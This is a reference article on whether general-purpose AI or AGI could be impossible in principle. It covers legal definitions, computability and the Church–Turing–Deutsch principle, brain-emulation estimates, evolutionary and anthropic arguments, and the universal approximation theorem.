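# Can general-purpose AI be ruled out in principle?

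## What general-purpose AI means and what would rule it out

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that performs competently across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including ones its makers did not build it for. A system that drafts contracts, repairs code, explains poems and plans journeys is at least a candidate, while a chess program is not, however well it plays. Some philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists argue that no machine could ever reproduce enough of human cognition to qualify, because logic, the make-up of the brain or the nature of understanding prevents it. Others reply that nobody has shown such a barrier, since brains are physical systems and a machine needs to match only enough of what they can do. Much of the dispute is about what "general" and "impossible" mean, because authors use both words in very different senses.

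European law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The Act's recitals give large generative models as the typical example, and count a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was trained on a large amount of data. Under a working criterion that the Commission adopted in 2025, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. These thresholds help regulators decide which companies the rules cover, but they measure a model's size, which is only a proxy for its competence. The presence of such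 models on the market therefore doesn't settle how much of human cognition a machine could cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for systems that perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a stronger standard that requires AI to match human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, defines it as the intelligence of a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a stricter definition, which Fortune (2026) reported as covering all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", up to the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists.

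### "Enough", "all", and "able to learn"

A single human task that no machine could ever do would refute the claim that machines can do all that humans can. To refute the claim that they can do enough to be general-purpose, a critic has to find a barrier that rules out so many abilities that the rest no longer count as a wide range. If somebody proved that no machine could compose a great symphony, AGI in Hassabis's sense would be impossible, but general-purpose AI would not be ruled out, just as the billions of people who can't compose symphonies still have general intelligence. Hardly any individual can do everything humans can, because that standard pools the abilities of the whole species. *Learning to Play* notes that some people are better at chess and weaker at tennis, and that very few are equally good at everything.

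Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, contrasts Morris and colleagues, who sort systems into narrow and general, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to the two-way split and propose five levels. Only systems at the top level handle all human cognitive tasks. On this scale, a barrier could permanently limit machines to the fourth level and they would still be very general.

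A second ambiguity is whether an AGI must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by this distinction and by scope (anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do). An essayist in The Hinternet, an online magazine, took AGI to be a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and argued that it is impossible because no system could know every language, secret ritual and private joke on Earth. After criticism, the essayist conceded that AGI's defenders mean a system that could learn such things. On meeting Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, for the first time, such a system could work out its sounds and grammar and learn to converse in it, as a human linguist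 might.

The concession greatly weakens the original argument, since no human could pass the "already knows everything" test either. The standard is still not easy to meet, because a system can have a great many skills and be poor at learning new ones. Hassabis lists continual learning and learning from a few examples among the remaining gaps.

### Processes, abilities and what computers can calculate

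A cognitive ability is something a mind can do, and a cognitive process is how it does it. For example, bubble sort and merge sort share the ability to sort a list, since both return the same sorted list, but they use different processes. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then merges the two. The process can still matter when time is short, because bubble sort needs up to about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items, while merge sort needs about 20 million.

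*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies objections to machine consciousness. It uses three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: which problem a system solves, what method it uses, and what it is physically made of. Consciousness is different from ability, but the same distinctions apply to objections to general-purpose AI. An argument that machines don't think the way people do is about the method. It counts against general-purpose AI only if working differently also prevents machines from solving the same problems.

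The usual account of what a computer can do starts from an idealised device that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and whether to change state or stop. A few rules are enough for simple arithmetic, such as adding one to a binary number. The head starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and the machine stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). Some Turing machines can read another machine's rules off the tape and carry them out, which is the principle behind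 the programmable computer.

In the same year the logician Alonzo Church gave a different-looking definition of what a method can calculate, and Turing proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. Later proposals turned out to be equivalent too. This agreement supports the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can calculate whatever one can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion. The thesis doesn't imply that thinking is a mechanical procedure, or that a computer can simulate every finite physical system, which is a separate conjecture called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

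Computationalism is the view that cognition is computation, or that computation can explain it. Campero and colleagues separate two versions. In one, which they trace to Turing, whether a system has a mind depends only on which functions it can compute. In the other, held by David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini among others, it also depends on how the system computes them. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that which method a physical object is running depends on the observer's interpretation. Chalmers and Piccinini answer that it is determined by the object's causes and effects, including what the object would have done with other inputs. The possibility of general-purpose AI doesn't depend on this dispute, because even if computationalism is false, a computer might still produce the right answers by a method that no mind uses. The narrower claim that the abilities themselves can't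 be computed would count against general-purpose AI.

Computationalists usually also accept multiple realizability, the idea that different materials can carry out the same function. Gears, transistors and a clerk with a pencil can all add. But materials are not interchangeable for every purpose. Campero and colleagues observe that a silicon duplicate of a human being, breathing oxygen, would exhale sand. They suspect that many defenders of a biological view of mind really hold that carbon is a better building material, which is a much weaker claim than that nothing else could work.

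### Five strengths of "impossible"

The strongest claim is that general-purpose AI is logically impossible, meaning that its description contradicts itself. A chess program that beats every opponent, including an exact copy of itself, is impossible in this way, and no advance in engineering could produce one.

Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature forbid it, as they forbid signals faster than light. Campero and colleagues sketch, without endorsing, a view that only carbon has the intrinsic nature needed for consciousness. To make a similar claim about ability, someone would have to name a task that physics prevents every material except carbon from performing.

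A problem is uncomputable if no Turing machine can give the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist. The standard example is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. An uncomputability argument against AI rests on the further claim that human minds solve some uncomputable problem. The limit applies to Turing machines and everything equivalent to them, so a device that worked on other principles might not be subject to it.

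An intractable problem is solvable in principle, but the resources needed to solve it grow too fast with its size. For example, a method might need 2^n steps for a problem of size n. On a machine that performs a trillion steps a second, it would finish in about 19 minutes at n = 50 but take about 40 billion years at n = 100, roughly three times the age of the universe. Campero and colleagues describe one objection of this type, that the brain's relevant computation is too complex for any digital system to finish in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

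The weakest claim is that something is possible in principle but nobody will have the data, energy or money to build it. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, make roughly this argument against the more ambitious definitions of AGI. They write that strong performance across every computable environment is "not realizable with finite resources". Hassabis had objected that brains are general in the Turing-machine sense, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

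Hassabis and his critics can both be right, because he is talking about what unlimited resources would allow and they are talking about what actual resources allow. The critics' argument is strongest against a system meant to perform infinitely many tasks. Dividing a finite supply of energy among them shrinks each task's share towards zero, which makes success physically impossible. For a long but finite list of tasks, the obstacle is the amount of resources required, which can change.

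### Doubt about present methods

Many researchers think that today's methods will not lead to AGI. This claim differs from the five above, though it is often confused with them. The most cited evidence for it is a survey that accompanied a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The survey had 475 participants, according to The Decoder. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

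The question was about one route to AGI and left open whether another exists. Elsewhere in the same report, in a chapter on robots and other agents with bodies, AAAI (2025) finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents with human-level performance or beyond. This is one chapter's cautious judgement, and nobody polled the membership on it, but it is consistent with the 76% result. Hassabis also combines the two views, guessing that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs.

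The survey is also dated. "Current approaches" meant those of 2024 and early 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial phase and from extra computation at the time of use, more than from larger models alone. A newer survey covers both questions. The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods suffice and 26.2% that they might. Only 3.9% (four people) said that AGI cannot be achieved, and 22.3% said that it already exists. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 52.4% and 3.9%.

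Answers to such polls depend heavily on wording. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes an AI Impacts survey that 1,580 researchers answered in late 2024. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The equivalent date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, although the two outcomes sound much the same.

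Doubts about current methods can develop into a claim that comes closer to ruling out general-purpose AI. Campero and colleagues point out that a critic may take the failings of present algorithms as evidence that every digital approach will fail similarly, or as a clue to the approach that will work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a particularly strong form of pessimism, which holds that current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. Even this view does not rule out humans inventing those architectures.

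### Four questions for a proposed barrier

An in-principle barrier is a reason why no machine of a stated kind could ever do something, as opposed to a reason why none does it yet. Four questions, which are this reference's own test and not a standard one in the literature, help to judge whether a proposed barrier rules out general-purpose AI:

1. Is it real?
2. Does it bind machines but not humans?
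3. Does it bind every kind of machine we could build?
4. Does it block abilities that generality needs?

The barrier rules out general-purpose AI only if the answer is yes each time. For instance, a limit that humans share can't explain why machines should fall short of humans.

The "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite against fully general AI, is a real limit, but it fails the test. The theorem says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every possible string of 0s and 1s is equally likely, the digit after 0101010 is a 1 in exactly half the cases, and a method that spots the pattern does no better than guessing at random. The mathematics is sound and applies to every machine that learns, so the first and third answers are yes. But it also applies to brains, and it blocks only abilities that nobody needs. The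 real world is full of regularities, unlike a random draw from all possible worlds, and a learner that exploits them does far better than chance. Goldfeder and colleagues don't conclude that capable machines are impossible, and they recommend that the field aim for a system that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do.

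## The argument that a computer could simulate the brain

The best-known reason for thinking that no such barrier exists comes from physics. The argument has three steps:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. Therefore a universal computer can do what a brain does.

A universal computer can run any program, as an ordinary laptop could if it had enough memory. The argument doesn't require a theory of intelligence. If it works, a programmer who didn't know how people reason could still make a machine reason by simulating the physics of a brain.

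### Deutsch's principle and Chalmers's premises

Step 2 is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal machine operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". These systems include anything one can experiment on, so they include brains. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps, each step involves only a finite part of it, and its rule can be written down in full. A simulation is perfect if the machine gives the same results as the original, with the same probabilities, however one prepares the two.

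*Simulation Quantization* (2014) points out that this standard concerns only inputs and outputs. A perfect simulation in Deutsch's sense therefore has the same abilities as the original, but its internal workings may differ.

Deutsch later applied the idea to AI in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He wrote that AGI "must be possible", even though he thought the field had made no progress in six decades. He reasoned that, given enough time and memory, some program can emulate whatever the laws of physics require an object to do, in arbitrarily fine detail. The essay doesn't explain how to find the right program, a problem Deutsch thought was mainly philosophical.

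In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) predicts that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human within centuries, barring disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. His "emulation argument" has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and an emulation of it would be an AI of this kind. By a machine he means a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and he notes that every organ of the body appears to be one.

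Chalmers sorts his opponents by the premise they reject. J. R. Lucas denied that the brain is only a machine, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computer could emulate it, and John Searle and Ned Block denied that the emulation would have to be intelligent. Deutsch's principle implies that a suitable program exists, but Chalmers's argument also requires that people be able to obtain it, which is much easier to doubt.

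### Could physics be uncomputable?

Nobody has proved the principle. Deutsch classed it with the conservation of energy as a general principle that no single experiment can refute. No experiment could show that all of the infinitely many possible programs fail to simulate a particular object. The evidence is indirect. If a well-tested theory of physics contradicted the principle, physicists would have to give the principle up. In 1985 Deutsch argued only that quantum theory is compatible with it. In a 2012 essay he made the stronger claim that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics.

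Classical physics does not satisfy the strict version. A classical object can be in a continuum of states, but a Turing machine has only as many finite inputs as there are whole numbers, so it can only approximate the object. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could do better. It computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, so it doesn't escape Turing's limits. An ordinary computer can also simulate any finite-dimensional quantum system to any desired accuracy, although *Quantum gravity computers* notes that this generally takes exponential time. The choice between the two kinds of computer could therefore make an enormous difference to how long a simulation takes, but very little difference to what is possible.

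The logician Robin Gandy proved the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis for classical physics, given some extra assumptions. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) sets out the proof. Gandy assumed that the laws are the same everywhere and at all times, that a finite region has only finitely many possible states, that influences travel at a limited speed, and that all but a finite part of space starts out inert. If space is divided into equal cubes, each cube has finitely many states, and its next state depends only on the present states of the cubes near it. A finite table can therefore list the next state for every combination of nearby states, and a Turing machine can apply the table cube by cube and moment by moment.

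Arrighi and Dowek show that the proof needs all of these assumptions. If a region could have infinitely many states, for instance, its behaviour could encode the answers to an uncomputable problem. Real physics breaks Gandy's version of this assumption, because even a qubit, the simplest quantum system, has a continuum of states. Arrighi and Dowek instead assume that measuring a finite region can give only finitely many outcomes, and they restrict the numbers that may appear in the description of a state. With these changes they give a quantum version of the theorem, though whether nature meets its conditions is a question for physics.

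The basic rules of quantum theory don't guarantee that a computer can simulate every physical process. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* (Nielsen, 1997) constructs processes that those rules allow but no computer could carry out. In Arrighi and Dowek's version, the process takes a single bit and a number that identifies a Turing machine. It flips the bit if that machine eventually stops and leaves the bit alone if the machine runs forever. Doing this twice restores the original bit, so the process is reversible, as quantum theory requires. But a device that carried it out could be used to solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

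Nielsen concluded that either the Church–Turing thesis needs revision or nature permits only some of the processes that the equations allow. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* objects that we can't use the thesis to rule out physical processes, because the evidence for it isn't about what physical objects can compute. This seems right, and for the same reason the ordinary thesis can't establish step 2.

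Uncomputable physics is therefore logically possible, but it would undermine the argument only if it occurred in brains and contributed to what they can do. Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that it does, while Deutsch finds quantum explanations of the brain's abilities implausible. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, an AI need not be a digital computer. If neurons use some special quantum process, engineers could try to build a device that uses it too. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical influences the brain and can't be reproduced artificially. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

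### Noise and precision

Voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary smoothly, while a digital computer rounds its numbers. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If, for illustration, an error doubled every 10 milliseconds, an initial error of one part in a trillion would grow as large as the signal in 0.4 seconds, after 40 doublings. Each extra decimal digit of precision would delay this by only about 33 milliseconds. No finite precision would keep the simulation on the same path as the original for long.

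Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford, accept this point. Since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, they think it very plausible that no simulation can follow a brain's exact path. But brains are also noisy. If a brain were returned to exactly the same state and run again, random disturbances would soon send it down a different path, and the person would still be able to speak French or do arithmetic. Whatever those abilities depend on must survive noise of that size. A model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise would therefore behave as the original might have.

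Such a model could have a particular woman's abilities, which are what matter for general-purpose AI, even though it would be useless for predicting what she will say next Tuesday.

### Simulated rain and simulated sums

Critics such as Searle have argued that simulated thinking is not thinking, just as simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. The comparison works for physical effects such as wetness. Rain wets a coat because water molecules cling to the fibres, and a weather program contains no water. But the comparison fails for a calculator, because people only want the answer from it, so a simulated calculator really does add.

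Most cognitive abilities are more like addition, which a computer simulation actually performs, than like rain, which it only represents. An emulated translator would produce real translations, and an emulated mathematician's proofs would be as valid as any others. For tasks that need hands, the emulation would need a robot. Chalmers avoids Searle's objection by defining intelligence, for his argument, as behaviour and the disposition to behave. This definition leaves open whether an emulation would be conscious, but it is the relevant standard for a claim about competence.

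Another problem is that "simulate" has two meanings. One computer can simulate another by reproducing its outputs exactly, whereas a computer model of a physical system usually only approximates it. According to *Simulation Quantization*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini finds both meanings in Deutsch's principle. A brain model would be approximate, so step 3 of the argument follows only if the approximation is good enough to preserve the brain's abilities.

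### The missing equations

Landgrebe and Smith make the most recent attack on the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They hold that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model complex systems such as human beings. They are materialists, and they object that nobody can know the brain's dynamics. They don't claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them.

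In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system at time t is e^(−iHt/ħ) multiplied by its starting state. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy and the interactions among its parts, and ħ is a constant of nature. A computer can use the formula only if somebody supplies H and the starting state. Landgrebe and Smith observe that for a brain, this would mean describing about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a description or any means of measuring the starting state.

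Landgrebe and Smith add that the principle is only a conjecture, which is true. They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't help to predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path of a system whose past is an unreliable guide to its future. This second objection is weak, because a living brain also follows a single path. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that human brains can respond adequately to surprises without preparation. An exact simulation that received the same inputs would respond just as well, without forecasting anything.

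The point about the equations and the starting state is much stronger. It makes a particle-by-particle copy of a brain look hopeless, and it counts directly against Chalmers's premise that people will be able to emulate one. But it concerns what people can find out, and Landgrebe and Smith grant that the brain could still be simulable in principle. To conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI, they have to show that any less detailed model would be unusable. A general-purpose AI also wouldn't need the exact state of a particular person's brain, since the state of any competent brain would do.

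### How coarse a model may be

A program that lets a modern computer run an old console's games keeps track of the bits in the console's memory and applies the rules that change them. It doesn't simulate the electrons in the console's chips. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that something similar will work for brains. They think an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but that nobody has to understand why the parts are arranged as they are.

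The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the task into "scanning", which means reading out the state of a particular brain, and "functionalization", which concerns how its parts work. These correspond to Landgrebe and Smith's starting state and equations, but at the level of neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) instead of particles. A study of the brain's computing power for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, sets a more modest target. One of its methods estimates the computation needed by a model just detailed enough to replicate the brain's performance on tasks.

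Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. *Brain performance in FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives their figures for the three levels that, according to AI Impacts, participants in their 2007 workshop considered the most plausible. The years are the earliest in which Sandberg and Bostrom projected that $1 million would buy enough computing power, based on their estimates for supercomputers and for commodity computers.

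| Level of detail | What the model follows | Operations per second | Supercomputer | Commodity computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the connections between them | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity within neurons as well | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | The chemistry of the cells as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The 2019 projection was too optimistic. In 2022, the American machine Frontier became the first on the public ranking of supercomputers to pass 10^18 operations a second, and it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Now that such machines exist, computing power is no longer the obstacle if a network of spiking neurons is detailed enough to emulate a brain. If the emulation must also include the cells' chemistry, it would take about ten million times as much computing power.

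### What emulations have reproduced so far

Which of these levels would suffice is an empirical question, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that nobody knows the answer. The report sets a stricter standard than Deutsch's by requiring an emulation to reproduce the original's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

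The roundworm *C. elegans* is an obvious first animal to simulate because it has only 302 neurons. Researchers mapped its connectome, the complete wiring diagram of its nervous system, decades ago. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the connectome and connected to a body now reproduce specific behaviours. The models still fall well short of reproducing everything the worm does, and the slow progress with such a small animal suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough. A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but generally not how strongly they affect each other or how chemical signals change the neurons' behaviour.

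The fruit fly has roughly 140,000 neurons, and several complete connectomes of adult flies now exist. Models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known dynamics of some of its circuits, and a single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system of this size. However, most connectomes lack the molecular detail that would help determine how each neuron behaves, and most models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond.

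Researchers can record activity across nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. They have also imaged several larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to see synapses, though they are still correcting errors in the reconstructions. No one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Data on both structure and activity from the same individual are also extremely rare, so modellers often have to guess how a neuron behaves from its shape and connections, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

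Groups with large clusters of processors have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain. These simulations used heavily simplified neurons and no map of an actual human brain, so they showed only that the hardware can handle networks of that size. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the speed of communication between processors as the main hardware limits, and consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit.

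The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

This record supports Landgrebe and Smith on one point, that nobody has all the equations and parameters even for a worm, but it is poor evidence that nobody ever will. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and they expect that experiments on small animals can show which biological details matter.

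### What brains gain from their material

A soap bubble settles into the shape with the smallest surface area without calculating anything, while a computer may need a lot of computation to find the same shape. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, used this example to ask whether brains might easily produce intelligence through their physical makeup, when computing it would take an impractical amount of computation. Topper rejected the argument. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, defends a related argument, drawing on biology.

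Chirimuuta calls a system "practically medium independent" if some formal description accounts for everything the system is known to do, and people can implement that description in a fundamentally different material with resources they could realistically have. Present neural networks run on silicon, but as models of the brain they leave out its chemistry, on which biological learning depends. A model that included all the relevant molecules might account for everything the brain does, but Chirimuuta expects that running it would take far too many resources.

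Chirimuuta expects no satisfactory compromise because the brain evolved when energy was scarce, and processing information takes the least energy when it uses whatever the available material already does. Chirimuuta compares this to signalling with an arm, which carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count but five bits if an observer can distinguish 32 angles. On this account, the brain evolved to use its molecules as efficiently as the 32-angle signal uses the arm, so a model that omits them also omits part of what the brain does. The brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses around 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much.

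This is a good argument that a digital copy of a brain would be inefficient, but not that it would be impossible. Five arms that can only go up or down carry the same five bits as the arm with 32 angles, so the digital version needs more arms but loses no information. Brains also had to run on the energy an animal could get from food, whereas a data centre can draw on a power station. Showing that a digital brain is out of reach would require an estimate of the resources it would need. Chirimuuta says that this estimate has yet to be made, and that it could show either a limit set by present energy supplies or a need for resources on a cosmic scale.

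It is also uncertain how much of the brain's chemistry is needed for its abilities. A molecule might keep a neuron alive or save energy without affecting any of the brain's answers. Chirimuuta replies that evolution had no reason to separate the brain's metabolism from its information processing, but acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model can omit. A study Chirimuuta cites found that an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

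Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI, including consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware. This conclusion doesn't extend to machines made of living tissue. Chirimuuta also accepts that artificial neural networks may develop, or may already have, "an alien form of information processing" that deserves to be called intelligence.

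## The argument that matching the brain's abilities needs no copy of it

Even if nobody can ever copy a brain, a machine might match its abilities by working differently. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that there is no generic brain for engineers to reproduce. People vary in ability, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Three arguments that a machine could do this need no model of the brain. They start from evolution, the mathematics of neural networks, and the failure of attempts to prove that no machine could.

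### What evolution proves

Chalmers offers an evolutionary argument alongside his emulation argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too, probably within centuries. Natural selection only keeps whichever variants leave more offspring, whereas an engineer can plan ahead and abandon a bad design. To make the argument clearer, Chalmers adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck has to reject the first.

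In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote an earlier version by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. The comparison also illustrates how an ability can be matched without copying the process, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

Shulman and Bostrom object that we would find that we had evolved however unlikely it was. Suppose that small improvements lead from simple nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. Suppose instead that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every civilisation that investigates its past will find that evolution produced it. Similarly, if a newspaper interviews only lottery winners, its readers can't tell from the interviews how good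 the odds were.

Human brains show that some arrangement of matter can be generally intelligent, even if evolution was lucky to produce them. But this objection does weaken the inference that engineers can succeed because evolution did. If workable designs are so rare that evolution found one by luck, engineers might never find another. The existence of brains also doesn't show that silicon would work as well as living tissue.

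### Was human intelligence a fluke?

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

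According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some relevant group. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, which cancels the other effect and leaves the two equally likely.

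Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all evolved observers find that they evolved. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution over extremely hard evolution by 10^1000, enough to outweigh almost any biological evidence. But the same reasoning has the very odd consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. This is a good reason not to rest the case for AI on the Self-Indication Assumption.

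Biology offers evidence that doesn't depend on the selection effect, which guarantees that we find intelligence among our own ancestors but not in other branches of the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

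It therefore seems unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal takes astronomical luck. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge two gaps in this evidence. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been a fluke, and no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. The second gap is weaker evidence of luck than it looks, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

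The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps intelligence required. A step is "hard" if it would take longer on average than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, assuming that about 1.1 billion years remain. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, it should appear this early on about 0.8^n of them. For seven hard steps this is 21%, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. For a hundred steps it would be about one in five billion.

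The model makes a long series of flukes implausible. It also implies that there has probably been at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But it limits only the number of hard steps, so a single one could still have been almost impossibly hard.

Engineers might try to avoid having to find a design themselves by running evolution again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating 10^25 neurons, roughly the number in all living animals, through a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. However, the inputs they list for the simplest models would give about 10^34 at the low end. Even 10^31 is ten trillion times the speed of the supercomputer Frontier. Selecting directly for intelligence would avoid much of the waste in natural evolution, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether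 this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. Repeating evolution therefore looks impractical, but it is only one way to search for a design.

### What a neural network can represent

Present AI systems mostly rely on neural networks, which combine many simple units and learn by adjusting the connections between them. Some networks are too simple for certain tasks. For example, a single unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot compute "A or B, but not both", whatever its weights. Adding a layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output solves this problem, and the universal approximation theorem shows that networks with such a layer can approximate a huge class of functions. George Cybenko proved one version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another.

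The theorem concerns continuous functions, whose outputs don't jump when the inputs change slightly. For any such function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error, some network with one hidden layer stays within that margin throughout the region. Landgrebe and Smith give the theorem in symbols. Let f be a continuous function from a closed and bounded set K of n-dimensional points to m-dimensional outputs, and let ε be any positive number. Then there are a number of hidden units k, tables of weights A and C, and a list of k constants b such that

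sup ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε over all x in K, where g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b).

Here "sup" means the largest error, or the smallest upper bound on the errors if there is no largest one. Each hidden unit applies σ, which can be any continuous function except a polynomial. If σ were a polynomial of degree 3, the network could compute only polynomials of degree 3 or less, however many hidden units it had.

For example, take f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, and let σ(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network g(x) = 0.5σ(x) + σ(x − 0.5) has two hidden units. Its graph is two straight line segments that meet the curve at 0, 0.5 and 1. The largest error is 0.0625, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. With k evenly spaced units, the largest error falls to 1/(4k²), so 16 units bring it below 0.001. This accuracy is not guaranteed outside the chosen range. At x = 10, the two-unit network gives 14.5 instead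 of 100.

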